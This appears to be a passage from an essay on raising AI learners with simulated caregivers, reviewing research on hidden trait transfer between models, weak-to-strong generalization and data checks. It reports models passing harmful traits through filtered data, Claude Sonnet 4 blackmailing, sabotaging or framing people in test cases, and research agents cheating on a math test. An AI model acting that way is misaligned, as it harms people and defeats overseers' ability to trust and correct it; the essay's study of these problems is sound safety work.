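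*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, uses the term "subliminal learning" for the passing of a trait from one model to another through training data that doesn't mention the trait. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students whose teacher had no favourite.

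Harmful behavior passed from teacher to student in the same way. The team used a teacher that gave harmful answers to many kinds of question, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. So did students trained on the teacher's written reasoning about math problems, even though the team kept only correct and harmless solutions. Students of well-behaved teachers did not change in this way.

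Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. It concerns two identical copies of a network, one of which is changed a little and becomes the teacher. If the other copy, the student, is trained to match the teacher's output, a small enough training step always moves it towards the teacher, whatever that output is about.

Roughly, this happens because each connection in a network affects many kinds of output. Suppose strengthening one connection increases the teacher's preference for owls and also makes it a little more likely to write 574. An identical student that learns to write 574 as often will tend to strengthen the same connection, which will increase its preference for owls too. In a network that started with different random weights, the corresponding connection does something else, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this effect. It also covers only a single small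 training step.

The owl teacher was an ordinary model with one extra instruction. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also used only an instruction to give teachers a favourite animal, and the preference passed to students in two other model families. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), instructing the teacher to prefer one colour could also raise the student's preference for related colours.

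These results matter for simulated parents, who usually get their characters from instructions. If a learner shares its mother's base model and trains on her words, her assigned patience might pass to it even through unrelated text, such as her shopping lists. But a realistic world also needs liars and bullies, and their traits might pass through innocent remarks. Developers could reduce the risk by training the learner to reproduce only the good characters' lines, or only its own. The learner would already have any faults in the base model itself.

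All of these students learned by imitating text. A learner that learned only from a caregiver's approval would get much less information about the caregiver, so the results apply most directly to scripted upbringings like the one with the grandfather who teaches forestry.

### Caregivers from another model family

Developers might avoid passing on hidden traits by choosing a caregiver unrelated to the learner. Premise 2 would then be false, because the learner could not pick up the trait from the caregiver's output. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they kept their learner's base model out of the simulated society, though for a different reason.

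The early evidence was encouraging. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the protection is incomplete. They used small models whose developers had varied one thing at a time, such as the random starting weights or the order of the training data. For each pairing, they ran the number experiment with many different training settings. They counted a run as successful only if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

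| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

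The points are percentage points of probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so they overstate the usual effect, especially in the lower rows. But there were too many successes for chance to explain. Across architectures, 774 runs succeeded, and chance alone would have produced more than 229 only one time in twenty. In a few of the successful runs the probability rose a lot, by up to 18.9 points.

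Transfer therefore doesn't require the same starting weights, data, size or architecture, but in this experiment it was much weaker when these differed. The drop was less steep within the OLMo family, where transfer fell from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 for models with different starting weights and training data.

Tang and colleagues also tried a second method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word. With this method, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the effect came from the probabilities of the animal words, and it fell sharply when the researchers removed those words from the training signal. A caregiver that only talks to the learner wouldn't reveal these probabilities, but developers often use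 them when they train one model to imitate another.

There are other reasons not to rely on this protection. A caregiver talks in sentences instead of numbers, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. In their own experiments, transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training, and a simulated childhood would also be long. Models with different names may also be related. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same earlier model.

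It is still unclear how much of this applies to large models and serious traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a kind of fine-tuning that leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights. They studied only preferences for animals, trees and colours. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used, as *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out, so others can't repeat the original experiment exactly.

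Using an unrelated caregiver doesn't prevent the open version of the problem, since a learner from any model family can understand a caregiver that praises lying. It may also force developers to use another company's model, whose training they know less about.

### Flawed parents

Human parents have faults too, but many raise children who are more honest or generous than they are. This is an objection to premise 4, that a learner can't end up with better values than the ones its caregiver taught it.

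The evidence from human families is hard to apply here. If Byrnes is right that ordinary homes have little lasting effect on adult personality, children may turn out better than their parents because the parents had little influence. In that case, a simulated parent would also have less influence, whether good or bad. Children also meet many adults with different faults. If a single language model played every adult a learner met, those adults might all share the same faults, and no neighbour would disapprove of what the parents had overlooked.

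Language models provide better evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved badly in 22% of test cases that gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They had the same model write conversations in which a user with an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude drafted each answer, then reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. After training on these conversations, a copy of the model behaved badly in about 1% of cases, far less often than the model that wrote them.

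Most of the improvement came from the rewriting; without it, the rate was still 19%. This suggests that the model could apply a standard that it didn't reliably meet, much as a parent who loses his temper can still explain why he shouldn't. The standard came from people. Some of the drafts came from a model given extra instructions to follow the constitution. The researchers removed those instructions before training, so, as with the owls, the student was trained without its teacher's instructions.

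A judge with the same faults was less useful. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios like the tests and kept only the answers in which the model behaved well, the rate fell just from 22% to 15%. Selecting answers with the model that normally supplied the reward worked even worse. The researchers think this model, like Claude, had a poor idea of good conduct in such situations.

The experiment succeeded on a fault that Anthropic had already found and could measure. Premise 1 is about faults that developers don't know of, for which they can't write a scenario or check a score. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to premise 4 as a general rule.

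### A learner with its own drives

A learner with social drives wouldn't have to adopt its caregiver's opinions. It could treat her reactions as evidence of how its behaviour affects her, and its concern for her would come from the drive. This contradicts premise 3. The food-sharing agents are the closest thing to evidence for this, because they learned to help from a partner's hunger, without anyone telling them that helping was good.

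In that experiment, a fixed rule determined when the partner was hungry. When a language model plays the mother, the model determines when she looks hurt or pleased. If the model tends to respond favorably to flattery, the mother will smile when the learner flatters her, and the learner will learn to flatter, just as it would from high ratings.

Developers could partly avoid this by letting the game engine determine what hurts the inhabitants. A kick would then cause pain regardless of how the language model would judge it. But no comparable rule exists for insults, broken promises or condescension, so the model would have to judge those. The mechanism in the reply is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very simple agents.

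### Students that surpass their teachers

Some AI researchers deny premise 4 in another way. They hope that a capable student will work out what a less capable teacher means and ignore its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. They measured the result as

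gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the large model when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, a model of GPT-4's size typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. Students recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded them for confidence in their own answers, even answers that contradicted the teacher's. But students usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two replies people would prefer. That task is the closest to learning values, because developers use such predictions as rewards.

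Burns and colleagues think the student succeeds when it already knows how to do the task and the teacher only has to bring out that knowledge. A language model knows a great deal about what people consider kind. But the experiments measured only the student's answers, not whether it would act on them.

Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. More teaching can make this worse. With unlimited examples, a student trained only to match its teacher would match it perfectly, including its errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which more examples from the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Five thousand hours with one caregiver could create the same problem by providing so many examples.

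Which mistakes a student copies depends on the student as well as the teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for simple linear students that learn to predict a number. In the basic case,

student's error = A + T.

A is the error the student would make even with a perfect teacher, and T is the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. The student filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

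If something similar is true of values, a powerful learner could filter out a caregiver's random mistakes, but it would copy a consistent bias, such as always siding with whoever is in charge, because it could easily represent one. That would be discouraging, because consistent biases are the faults that amount to bad values.

More recent work has raised the scores, but so far only in small experiments. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that a gap has persisted between students of weak teachers and students trained on correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The teacher had only 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. When Wen and colleagues tried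 one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's training system, with Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't expected. In a mathematics test, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the teacher. In August 2026 Anthropic went further and had Claude work on its own to train other models to reduce faults such as deception. If models come to design upbringings as well as take part in them, the circularity problem will apply to the designers too.

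A chain of caregivers could still improve from one generation to the next. Suppose a caregiver behaves badly in 22% of situations, and each learner keeps half of its caregiver's faults and adds new ones in 2% of situations. The rate of bad behavior falls to 13%, then 8.5%, and eventually settles at 4%. If learners kept all of the faults, the rate would rise by 2 points each generation. Burns and colleagues tried something like this by training a series of gradually larger models, each on the previous one's answers. This helped with chess puzzles and slightly with language tasks, but not with predicting people's preferences.

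### Checking the lessons

The last reply is that premise 5 is false, because developers could read a sample of what the caregiver says and remove anything that teaches bad values. This is practical for the open version. If one in a thousand of the 169,000 examples from Liu's simulated society had taught something bad, there would be 169 bad examples, and reviewers would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one. They would also have to recognise it. A single conversation in which a mother forgives a lie looks harmless, and the lesson may only become apparent across many conversations in which she forgives every lie.

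Reading the training data doesn't work when the trait is hidden. Cloud and colleagues looked through many of the number lists and asked language models to find the trait, but neither method was reliable. Hadley and Gultepe had some success by looking at how the data would change a model that trained on it. The direction of that change matched the trait, but only when they had given the teacher its trait by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They didn't show that the check works when the trait comes from instructions, as it does for most simulated parents.

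Developers can also check the caregiver itself rather than the text it produces. The *Nature* paper recommends examining where models and training data came from as well as how the models behave. Tang and colleagues found that testing the caregiver's preferences isn't enough, because teachers with equally strong preferences passed them on to different degrees, depending on how the documents that gave them the preference had expressed it.

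Developers could also check how the learner has turned out. Li and Cai show that developers with several imperfect teachers may be unable to tell which of them a student should trust, however much unlabelled data they have. In one example, two situations look identical without the right answers but call for opposite choices. A modest number of correct answers can be enough to decide. With five teachers, developers need those answers to estimate at most four unknown quantities, however complex the student is.

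This result, too, covers only linear students, but developers could compare caregivers as they would upbringings, by testing each caregiver's learner among strangers. People would then make the judgements that the models can't be relied on to make, without having to raise the learners themselves. They would have to choose situations in which they can tell good conduct from bad, and there may be fewer of these as learners become more capable than their judges.
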